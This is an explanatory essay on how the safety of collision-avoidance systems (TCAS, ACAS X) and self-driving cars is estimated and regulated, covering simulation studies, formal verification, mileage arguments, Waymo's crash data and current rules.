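A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision in an encounter with the system, divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 5% means the system reduces near mid-air collisions by 95%, counting any that it causes.

*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) used the new model to compare versions 7.0 and 7.1. One change in 7.1 addressed version 7.0's failure to reverse its advice in time, which had contributed to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended on a controller's instructions. The other change replaced the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level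 off", because pilots had often done the opposite of what the old announcement meant.

Espindle and colleagues simulated 500,000 encounters with each version. About 3 in 1,000 encounters in the model would end in a near collision without TCAS, so they used importance sampling to make close passes far more common. Under their sampling rule, about 45% of the simulated aircraft pairs were on course for a near collision.

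| Situation | Risk ratio, version 7.0 | Risk ratio, version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots obey | 1.61% | 1.59% |
| Both have TCAS but one pilot ignores it | 9.85% | 9.61% |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% |

With version 7.1, about 1 encounter in 20,000 ends in a near collision when both pilots follow its instructions. Aircraft in the data had an encounter every 61 flight hours on average, which works out to roughly one near collision per 1.2 million flight hours. Espindle and colleagues warned that airliners probably have far fewer encounters than the general traffic used to calculate that average.

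Both versions faced the same encounters, so the small difference of 0.02 percentage points can't be explained by one version getting easier encounters. When pilots obeyed the system, the upgrade prevented 11.8 near collisions per billion flight hours that version 7.0 would have allowed, and caused 0.67 that 7.0 would have prevented. Espindle and colleagues concluded that keeping the old version was riskier than upgrading.

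The simulated pilots either obeyed after a standard delay or did nothing. The results therefore don't cover pilots who did the opposite of what they were told, even though those pilots were the reason for the new wording.

The ratios also depend heavily on the airspace. When Lincoln Laboratory tested version 7.0 with a European encounter model, the risk ratio with one disobedient pilot was 23.1%, more than twice the American figure. More aircraft in the European data were climbing or descending, which makes it harder for TCAS to predict where they will be. The same system's failure rate changed with its operational profile, as it did with the Pentium's division error.

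### A table computed from costs

TCAS uses a large collection of rules that engineers wrote and adjusted over decades. Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), instead looks up its advice in a numerical table. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how a computer generates the table from a Markov decision process, a model of decisions whose outcomes are partly random.

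Each state describes the aircraft's relative height, their vertical speeds, the current advisory and the time left before their paths cross. The choices are the possible advisories, including no advisory. Chance determines how the pilots and aircraft move in the next second. The designers assign a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to alerting the pilot, reversing an advisory or strengthening it.

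The computer starts at the moment the paths cross, when each state either is or isn't a near collision. It then moves back one second and, for each state, calculates a total penalty for every advisory by averaging the penalties of the states that could follow and adding the penalty for the advisory itself. It keeps the advisory with the lowest total and repeats the process second by second until the table is complete, which took about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

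Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 1. If an alert would cut the chance of a near collision from 0.05% to 0.01%, the average penalty is 0.5 without the alert and 1.1 with it, so the table selects no alert. If an alert would cut the chance from 2% to 0.1%, the average penalty is 20 without the alert and 2 with it, so the table selects the alert.

This can lead to advice that looks odd. When two aircraft are at the same altitude, the table's advice is often to wait, because one of them will probably drift up or down and make it clear whether to climb or descend.

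### The worst starting position

von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied probabilistic model checking to an early version of the table with about 4.8 million states. PRISM could not analyse even a simplified version, so they wrote their own tool. They calculated the probability of a near collision from every starting state 40 seconds before the paths crossed. In the worst case it was 6.92 in 10,000.

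Most of that risk came from pilots who responded late. In the model, a pilot who receives a first instruction to climb or descend has a 1 in 6 chance each second of starting to follow it. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou considered only cases in which the pilot always responded at once, the worst probability fell to 2.3 in 100 million, about 30,000 times lower. Ordinary simulation would need about 17 billion runs to estimate such a small probability to within 10%.

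The calculation was approximate because it divided heights and speeds into steps. For a mix of starting positions chosen to make collisions likely, the smallest steps gave a near-collision probability of about 2.9 in 10,000. A set of 38.8 million simulations without these steps gave 2.5 in 10,000. Larger steps gave higher estimates, so the error seemed to make the system look worse than it was, though this was not guaranteed.

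A more serious limitation is that they tested the table on the same model of pilots and aircraft that was used to produce it. If real aircraft manoeuvre more sharply than the modelled ones, both the table and its test will be wrong in the same way. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found the probabilities less useful than the examples that came with them. In one example, the other aircraft began to climb, ACAS X told its own pilot to descend, and the other aircraft then descended too.

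### Proving which advice is safe

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) avoids probabilities. If the system tells a descending pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the slowest response that counts as obeying follows a curve until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then a straight climb. A flat cylinder around the aircraft, 500 feet in radius and extending 100 feet above and below it, moves along this path. The advice is safe if the other aircraft stays below everything the cylinder sweeps through, because a pilot who climbs faster only moves further away.

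Jeannin and colleagues wrote formulas for these safe regions and proved them correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions. A program could then check each entry in the table with simple arithmetic. They compared the regions with all 648,591,384,375 points in a newer version of the table:

| Result | Pilot responds after 3 seconds | Pilot responds at once |
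|---|---|---|
| Advice safe, or no safe alternative | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) |
| Counterexample: safer advice available | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |

The 97.7% includes positions from which no advisory could be proved safe, so it is not the share of safe advice. Nor is the 2.3% a failure probability, because it weights every point in the table equally, regardless of how often, if ever, aircraft reach that position, and the table has more points where the danger is greater.

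The proof assumes that both aircraft keep a straight horizontal course, that the other aircraft never changes its vertical speed, and that the sensors are perfect. It also assumes that the pilot keeps following the same advisory, so some counterexamples are false alarms, because ACAS X would correct the advisory a few seconds later. The comparison covered only the points stored in the table, not the values ACAS X calculates between them or the adjustments it makes in flight, for example near the ground.

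Within these limits, the proof covers every encounter, however rare, and nobody has to estimate how often each one happens. The work also uncovered real problems. In one counterexample, two aircraft were about to cross in height and pass safely, but an ACAS X instruction to the climbing pilot to stop climbing put them on course for a near collision about 20 seconds later. The table's estimate of the time until they would meet was wrong. The developers began to improve the timing estimates, and Jeannin and colleagues report that other counterexamples also led to design changes.

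### Searching for likely failures

A simulation that draws encounters at random spends most of its time on safe ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to search directly for near collisions. Their program chose the random numbers that determined how the simulated pilots flew. It earned a large reward for a near collision. If the aircraft missed each other, it lost points in proportion to the distance between them. It also lost points for each unlikely manoeuvre, so it searched for the most plausible ways a near collision could happen.

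The program found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft. Ordinary random simulation found none in a limited amount of computing time. The 18% doesn't measure how often ACAS X fails, because the program was steering the aircraft towards near collisions. Many of the failures needed an improbable combination, such as a sharp turn during a fast climb.

The most important discovery was a rare conflict among three aircraft. The systems coordinate in pairs which aircraft should climb and which should descend, and these agreements can conflict so that all three aircraft receive the same instruction and keep converging at the same height. The development team already knew of this problem and was working on it.

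Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS by searching simulations for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. This fits other evidence that ACAS X is safer, but the ratio of the two counts isn't a ratio of risks, and the 28 cases show that the new system does worse in some encounters.

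### Better than the system in service

The evidence for adopting ACAS X rested mainly on comparison. Lee and colleagues reproduce results that the FAA presented to RTCA, the standards body that also writes the rules for aircraft software:

| Simulated encounters | Near-collision probability with TCAS 7.1 | With ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 million from Lincoln Laboratory's model | 2.2 in 10,000 | 1.7 in 10,000 | 20% |
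| 75.2 million from a second set | 4.4 in 10,000 | 3.6 in 10,000 | 17% |
| 100,000 from a set named after the late-reversal problem | 4.1 in 100 | 1.9 in 100 | 54% |

ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, alerted about half as often as TCAS in a separate set of encounters. RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018.

TCAS already had decades of service behind it, so a new system could be compared with it. This avoided the hardest part of an absolute claim, which is proving that a system meets a fixed limit such as one failure in a billion hours. Some modelling errors also cancel in a comparison. If the model makes encounters seven times too common, both systems' rates of near collisions per hour are seven times too high, but the ratio between them is unchanged.

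An error in the mix of encounters does not cancel out when two systems are compared. Suppose the old system is equally risky in simple and complicated encounters, and a new one halves the risk in simple encounters but doubles it in complicated ones. If 80% of encounters are simple, the new system cuts the overall risk by 20%. If only 60% are simple, it raises the risk by 10%.

Giannakopoulou, Guck and Schumann (2016), in *Exploring Model Quality for ACAS X*, object that standard certification doesn't cover the probabilistic model used to produce the system's lookup table, because the aircraft carries the table but not the model. Regulators check the model only indirectly, by confirming that ACAS X performs at least as well as TCAS. Giannakopoulou and colleagues argue that developers should also measure how closely the model matches the real world.

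### Estimates that favoured the new system

*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, gives reason for concern about how validation studies handle altimeter error. The usual method is to simulate each encounter with perfect instruments, then allow for altimeter error by treating the final vertical distance as slightly uncertain. The Dutch study put the errors into the simulation, so that they could affect the system's advice.

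Small sensor errors sometimes changed the outcome of an encounter completely. The study simulated one encounter repeatedly with such errors. In one run, TCAS told the pilot to level off and then climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically. In another, it told the pilot to keep descending, and they passed 53 feet apart. Adding a little uncertainty to the final distance can't reproduce a difference like that.

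The usual method often gave lower near-collision probabilities than the fuller simulation, and the gap was larger for ACAS Xa:

| Type of encounter | Usual estimate for TCAS | Usual estimate for ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Turns only | 5% lower | 39% lower |
| Changes in vertical speed only | 7% lower | 17% lower |
| Both | 5% lower | 9% lower |

According to the study, this is possibly because the developers repeatedly adjusted the costs behind ACAS Xa after looking at estimates made in the usual way, which may have made the table especially good at encounters without sensor errors. TCAS uses more general rules, which left less room for fitting it to the test. If so, comparing the two systems does not cancel the error, because the designers had optimised only ACAS Xa against the faulty estimate.

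The study doesn't show that ACAS Xa is worse. It used a development version and artificial encounters that did not represent any real airspace, and ACAS Xa still performed better in most cases where pilots followed the advisories. The study recommends simulating altimeter errors directly in future validation.

Whether pilots followed instructions mattered far more than the choice of system. The study cites American data, excluding approaches to parallel runways, in which pilots followed only 62% of first instructions to climb or descend. Validation studies usually account for this by taking a weighted average of the results when both pilots obey and when one never responds. If we do the same with the 2009 figures for TCAS 7.1, a response rate of 62% raises the risk ratio from 1.59% to about 4.6%. By comparison, the upgrade from version 7.0 had lowered the ratio by 0.02 percentage points.

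### Simulated landings

Automatic landing is easier to simulate convincingly, because engineers can land the real aircraft repeatedly and compare the results with the simulation. But flight trials alone can't show that a system meets later limits on where the aircraft touches down, just as they couldn't show that one met the British accident target of the 1960s. FAA guidance from 1999 allowed a one-in-a-million chance of touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway, and the same chance of touching down more than 2,700 feet past it.

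By the rule of three, demonstrating either limit directly would take three million landings without a miss. Manufacturers instead simulate landings with varying winds, aircraft weights and guidance errors, and use a much smaller number of real landings to check the simulator. The real landings can show that the simulator gets the average touchdown point and the usual spread right, but they provide much less evidence about the one landing in a million that falls far outside that spread. The claim therefore still depends on how well the simulator models rare conditions.

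### Rules for components that learn

The Dutch study describes the method behind ACAS X as a form of reinforcement learning carried out before the system enters service. In 2023 the European regulator, EASA, published guidance for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer, but European guidance did not yet cover reinforcement learning. For supervised learning, EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the trained component does its intended job, works on situations outside its training data and tolerates disturbances. The Dutch study argues that the same aims suit ACAS X, which should handle a broad range of encounters despite sensor errors and unpredictable pilots.

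In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that developers train and freeze before use from AI that keeps learning in service, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint group to write a process standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for aircraft products that contain machine learning. Like DO-178C, such a standard does not provide a failure rate.

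## How much evidence does a self-driving car need?

Car makers used to divide safety evidence much as aviation did. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Under it, engineers list the ways a system could malfunction and rate each one by how serious the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. The ratings give a safety level from A to D. A fault that suddenly turns the wheels at motorway speed would normally be level D.

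The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. At level D, such failures should break a safety requirement less than once in 100 million hours. For software, the standard lists methods for designing, reviewing and testing code, and recommends more of them at higher levels, but it gives no failure rate.

This division assumes that a car becomes dangerous when something in it malfunctions, and that a human driver deals with everything else. But an automated driving system can cause a crash with every part working, and a fault tree of broken components would not include such a crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, then as something unknown. Each time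 it changed the label it ignored her earlier movements, so it never predicted her path correctly. The human safety driver was looking away.

ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers dangerous behaviour in a system without faults. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger it, such as low sun or an oddly shaped load on a lorry. They correct the hazards they know about, or keep the car away from them. They also have to search for hazards nobody has thought of, and argue that few remain. To support that argument, the standard leaves the manufacturer to choose an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum tolerable crash rate, and to work out how much testing would support the claim that the car meets it.

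*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU rules for driverless vehicles, uses both ideas. "Functional safety" covers malfunctions, and "operational safety" covers hazards that arise without one, such as a missed detection, fog or another road user's mistake. The randomness in operational hazards comes mostly from traffic and weather. A company can't control those, but it can limit where and when its cars drive, and engineers call these limits the operational design domain.

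### Hundreds of millions of miles

The obvious way to measure a self-driving car's crash rate is to drive it and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far test cars would have to go in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Their benchmark was human driving in the United States in 2013, with 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no deadlier than human drivers, testers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. One death raises the distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

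Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes longer, because testers need to see about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. If the car is as safe as a human driver, that means 8.8 billion miles. Showing an improvement is harder still. If *h* is the human rate and *c* the car's true rate, the distance is

*n* = *c* × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(*h* − *c*)]².

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Showing that a car is 20% safer takes 11 billion miles, and showing that it is 5% safer takes 215 billion, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

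| What testers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A true improvement of 20% | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first figure and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing a car. They thought even these distances were optimistic because the calculation treats the rate for human drivers as exactly known. Many crashes go unreported, and the death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

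In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply that April, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. That would require a million miles, which a hundred cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. But crash counts can stand in for deaths only if the same share of crashes is fatal for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. A car that never has minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian could have a low crash rate and a high death rate.

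Another objection is that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. The Bayesian methods described earlier include that knowledge. But a researcher who worked on such methods for cars conceded in a later post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims "remain hard to prove".

### A proof about blame

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, wanted to avoid driving these distances. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), they proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of mathematical rules for driving. They proved that a car that follows the rules will never cause an accident, provided their assumptions about other drivers hold. The car may still be in an accident, for example if another car hits it from behind.

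The simplest rule sets the gap to the car in front. Suppose that both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour):

1. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows, at 8 metres per second squared, and stops after 25 metres.
2. The rear car takes half a second to respond. In the worst case it is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, so it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
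3. It then brakes at no less than 4 metres per second squared and stops after another 55.1 metres.

The rear car needs 65.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so a gap of 40.4 metres is enough. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within its response time. Other rules cover cutting in, giving way and places where parked cars block the view. The guarantee is exact and involves no probabilities.

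The required gap depends on the figures assumed for braking and response time. If the rear car could be relied on to brake at 6 metres per second squared, 22 metres would be enough. If worn tyres reduced its braking to 3, it would need about 59 metres, and a car keeping a gap of 40 could crash while obeying the rule. Cautious figures cover more situations but leave a long gap that other drivers will pull into. Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast pointed out in 2019 that slopes, bends and patches of ice also change braking distances, so the car needs information about them in time.

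The proof also assumes that the car correctly detects where everyone is. Herzberg's death was a failure of perception, and a rule about distances doesn't help if the car misperceives what is in front of it. For perception, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues returned to probability, aiming for at most one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours. They noted that testing this directly would take about 30 billion miles, and proposed using three separate sensing systems and going with the majority. If errors are independent and each system makes one in about 55,000 hours, two will be wrong together about once in a billion hours. Testers could then check each system separately with about 100,000 hours of data.

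This is the same multiplication that aviation researchers had rejected for separately written programs. The argument in the 2017 paper allows for some dependence between the systems, but somebody has to establish how much there is. If 1% of each system's errors come from something that misleads two of them at once, such as heavy spray, a dangerous error will happen about once in 5 million hours, nearly 200 times the target rate.

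### Making the traffic more dangerous

Ordinary driving is mostly uneventful, so engineers doing accelerated testing use importance sampling to make dangerous events more common in simulated traffic. Ding Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan applied this to human drivers who change lanes in front of an automated car. They reported in 2017 that it reduced the driving needed by a factor of 2,000 to 20,000.

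If the simulated cars around a self-driving car make every decision aggressively, they cause crashes that would almost never happen in real traffic. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), by Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues, describes surrounding cars that drive normally most of the time, with behaviour modelled on records of human driving. In critical situations, a neural network raises the probability of a manoeuvre likely to cause a crash, such as a sudden cut-in. The researchers removed uneventful stretches from the training data so that the network learned only from moments when its choice mattered. They also tested a real car on closed tracks, where its software responded to simulated traffic.

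They reported a speed-up of between 1,000 and 100,000 times. If the same speed-up held for deaths, Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles would fall to between 88,000 and 8.8 million.

The estimate is only as accurate as the model of normal traffic. Suppose simulated drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 miles, and the car crashes in 1 of every 1,000 such cases. The estimate will be one crash in 10 million miles. If drivers in a new city cut in five times as often, the true rate is one crash in 2 million miles, and running more simulations won't correct the error. Drivers may also behave differently around a car with nobody at the wheel, and engineers can't learn that from records of ordinary traffic.

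Feng and Liu later co-wrote *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which makes a broader case for probabilistic guarantees. The paper argues that proving a car safe in every situation is impractical, because the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of relevant details and the software is too complex to analyse. It also accepts that simulation alone may understate the risk. It proposes proving that the overall probability of failure is below a chosen threshold, then lowering the threshold as the system improves.

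Their approach treats some uncertainties as chance and others as choices, much as a Markov decision process does. The weather doesn't depend on the car, so engineers can measure how often it rains. The behavior of people who react to the car, or deliberately try to confuse it, has no stable frequency, so He and colleagues suggest assuming the worst that is reasonable. This division is sensible, but a proof about real roads would also need a limit on how much simulated traffic differs from real traffic, which only observation can supply.

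### What the fleets have shown

Since Kalra and Paddock's paper, one company has driven far enough to count injuries. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety page. It drove about 50 million of those miles in three months.

Waymo compares its crashes in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures cover surface streets but not motorways, and Waymo's own crash data follow the reports that companies must send to the federal government. Waymo found 82% fewer crashes with injuries, a reduction of 841, which implies about 185 such crashes compared with about 1,025 expected for human drivers. It found 95% fewer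 crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) also lists reductions of 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

With 185 injury crashes, luck explains very little of the difference. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for all of it. The figure for serious injuries is less precise. In 2025, after 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers reported a reduction of 85%. By March 2026, after about 221 million miles, Waymo put it at 94%, or 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 50. A count of 3 is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 82% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right.

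None of this settles the question about deaths. Waymo's mileage is close to 275 million, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. Waymo was not to blame, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include the crash. At its pace in the spring of 2026, the company would need more than 50 years to drive the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20% improvement.

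An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, supports the general finding but gives a smaller effect. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68%, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This needn't conflict with Waymo's 82%, which counts only crashes with injuries. If both figures are right, Waymo's crashes are also milder than those of human drivers, which undermines Bishop's assumption that the share of serious crashes stays the same.

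The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin is an exception to Waymo's lower crash rate. Austin accounted for only about 7% of Waymo's miles by March 2026, so even a poor result there would barely affect the total. An average over five cities is therefore weak evidence about a sixth. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was more sceptical of the study as a whole, because crash data are much harder to sort through for automated cars than for human drivers.

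Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). This complicates the comparison with human drivers because an empty car, unlike a human-driven one, has no occupants to injure. But even if every recorded injury had been to someone in the Waymo, and half of all its miles were empty, filling those cars would only double the 185 crashes, and the reduction would still be about 64%.

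Unreported human crashes could bias the comparison the other way, against self-driving cars. Carscoops cites estimates that about 32% of human crashes with injuries are never reported to the police, while companies like Waymo must report even minor crashes. It concludes that the real gap is probably wider. That follows only if the benchmark doesn't already correct for unreported crashes.

These results describe past driving, and Waymo keeps changing its software and adding cities. The company itself calls the data "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to decide whether a system is ready. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why people should believe that a system is safe enough for the job it will do, and gives the evidence for each step.

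### A number, a safety case or both

Regulators have mostly asked for the safety case too.

| Rules | What the car must match | Numerical limit on deaths or crashes | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (2026) | A competent and careful human driver | None | Required |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Comparable transport with human drivers | Suggested, not required | Required in substance |
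| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent human drivers | None | Left to later rules |
| US federal rules | No safety rule in force in May 2026 | None | In proposals only |

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its rules in two versions. One is binding on countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and the other is a template for countries such as the United States and China, which decide separately whether to use it (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the binding version as Regulation 185. Reports differ on when the rules take effect, perhaps because the two versions follow different legal procedures. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars,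 says UN* (2026) gave January 2027.

Manufacturers must run a safety management system that outsiders audit, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor their cars after release. Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on these duties and the safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, draws the same contrast between "safety assurance" and explicit performance figures.

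The rules don't define the competent and careful driver numerically. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea, and presumes no single approach to be better. The choice makes a large difference. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, like Waymo's, is an average that includes drunk drivers, and alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Leaving those crashes out would lower the human rate from 1.09 to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and raise the distance needed without a death from 275 million miles to about 466 million. (This ignores the small share of miles that drunk drivers cover.)

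A footnote in the EU regulation says that one death in 10 million hours of operation "could be considered" as an acceptance criterion for bringing a system to market, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The manufacturer may use another measure if it shows that the risk is no greater than in comparable human-driven transport. At 25 miles per hour, the footnote's rate is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American average.

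By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate. The EU limited most driverless types to 1,500 new registrations a year, and 1,500 cars working ten hours a day would take about five and a half years to accumulate those hours. No manufacturer could therefore demonstrate the rate on the road before approval, so manufacturers have to argue towards it with simulation and other evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit on registrations only for cars that park themselves, at up to 30 kilometres per hour, and left the footnote unchanged.

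The regulation also sets some exact requirements, which resemble RSS. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact is at least

*v*/(2*b*) + *r* + *s*/2,

where *v* is the difference in speed, *b* the car's strongest braking, *r* its reaction time and *s* the time the brakes take to reach full force. For most cars the regulation sets these at 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the limit is 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. With less warning than this, the regulation accepts that the car may be unable to avoid a crash.

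Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, which must be designed to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. The Act gives no figure for either. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, had recommended that developers submit a safety case. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

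In the United States, the Department of Transportation published the UN template for comment in January 2026, but Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving in force that May. In 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would submit independent assessments of their safety cases. Federal regulators already require crash reports, but these arrive only once the cars are on the road.

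## What persuaded regulators, and were the numbers right?

Aviation regulators limited each catastrophic failure condition to about one occurrence in a billion flight hours before any type of airliner had flown that long, so results can't have persuaded them. They may have found the arguments for the limit convincing, or needed a rule they could defend to the public and in court. The long and unusually good safety record that followed could have made the calculations look more accurate than they were.

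### Good arguments or useful numbers?

RTCA's committees rejected estimates of the errors left in software, and the FAA doesn't let manufacturers justify a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic by calculating that the failure is very unlikely. An agency that wanted figures only for show would have accepted both, so arguments clearly had some influence on regulators.

Regulators accepted a list of objectives for software in place of a failure rate, and a list can serve the same public purpose as a number. *Watching the Watchmaker*, by the sociologist John Downer (2009), cites the historian Theodore Porter's argument that strict rules and measurements seem to take personal judgement out of a decision, so officials rely on them when people have reason to doubt an official's impartiality.

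Nuclear power gives this explanation more support. A US study in 1957 examined how much harm a major reactor accident could do. According to *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017), many people in the early 1970s believed that public discussion of such disasters would make nuclear energy politically impossible. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 offered a way to avoid that discussion. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment, a method in which analysts list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and add up their probabilities. The study estimated such a low probability of major disasters that regulators stopped examining their consequences.

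NASA, by contrast, tried early forms of the method during the Apollo programme in the 1960s but judged the estimated risk too high. According to slides from NASA (2018), it then abandoned quantitative risk assessment until after it lost the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. If institutions keep convenient numbers and discard awkward ones, their acceptance of a number is weak evidence that it is right, though a number wanted for political reasons can still be right.

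The safety record helps explain why aviation regulators kept their limit, since the FAA gives the record as its reason, but not why they adopted it. Whether the record also shows that the calculations were accurate is a separate question.

### The puzzle of the reliable airliner

Downer argues that it doesn't, in six steps:

1. Regulators have to judge an airliner or a reactor before it enters service, so they can't wait for its record.
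2. Tests alone can't show a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Engineers therefore test components and multiply the results, on the assumption that duplicate parts fail independently.
3. Every test and model leaves something out, and engineers have to judge which omissions matter. No procedure can show that they have thought of everything.
4. In most engineering, a small mismatch between the test and the world does little harm. But one overlooked cause that arises every ten million hours is enough to ruin a claim about a billion hours.
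5. Tests and models therefore can't establish the reliability that regulators ask for. Designers shouldn't be able to achieve it either, because they rely on the same tests and models to find weaknesses.
6. Airliners achieve it anyway, as the record of thousands of nearly identical aircraft shows.

The FAA's bird-strike test illustrates the third step. Testers fire freshly killed birds into a running engine, because birds that have been frozen and thawed lose moisture. Critics want the birds to hit at 250 knots instead of 200, since aircraft may fly that fast at low altitude. The FAA replies that the slower bird puts more stress on the blades, but a pilots' union doubts this. Birds also fly in flocks, so two engines can suck them in at once, which undermines the multiplication in the second step.

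Sometimes the omission goes unnoticed until an aircraft fails. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large section of its fuselage over Hawaii. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, explains that its designers had misunderstood how aluminium fatigues when certain rivets, small manufacturing flaws and salty air combine. The safety tests missed the problem because the designers had never tried that combination.

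Downer resolves the puzzle by arguing that the industry really relies on experience with earlier aircraft, rather than on tests and models. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly huge numbers of similar aircraft, and investigators learn from each failure, so the FAA can predict how a new type will perform from the record of its predecessors. For example, manufacturers put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after decades of use in military aircraft.

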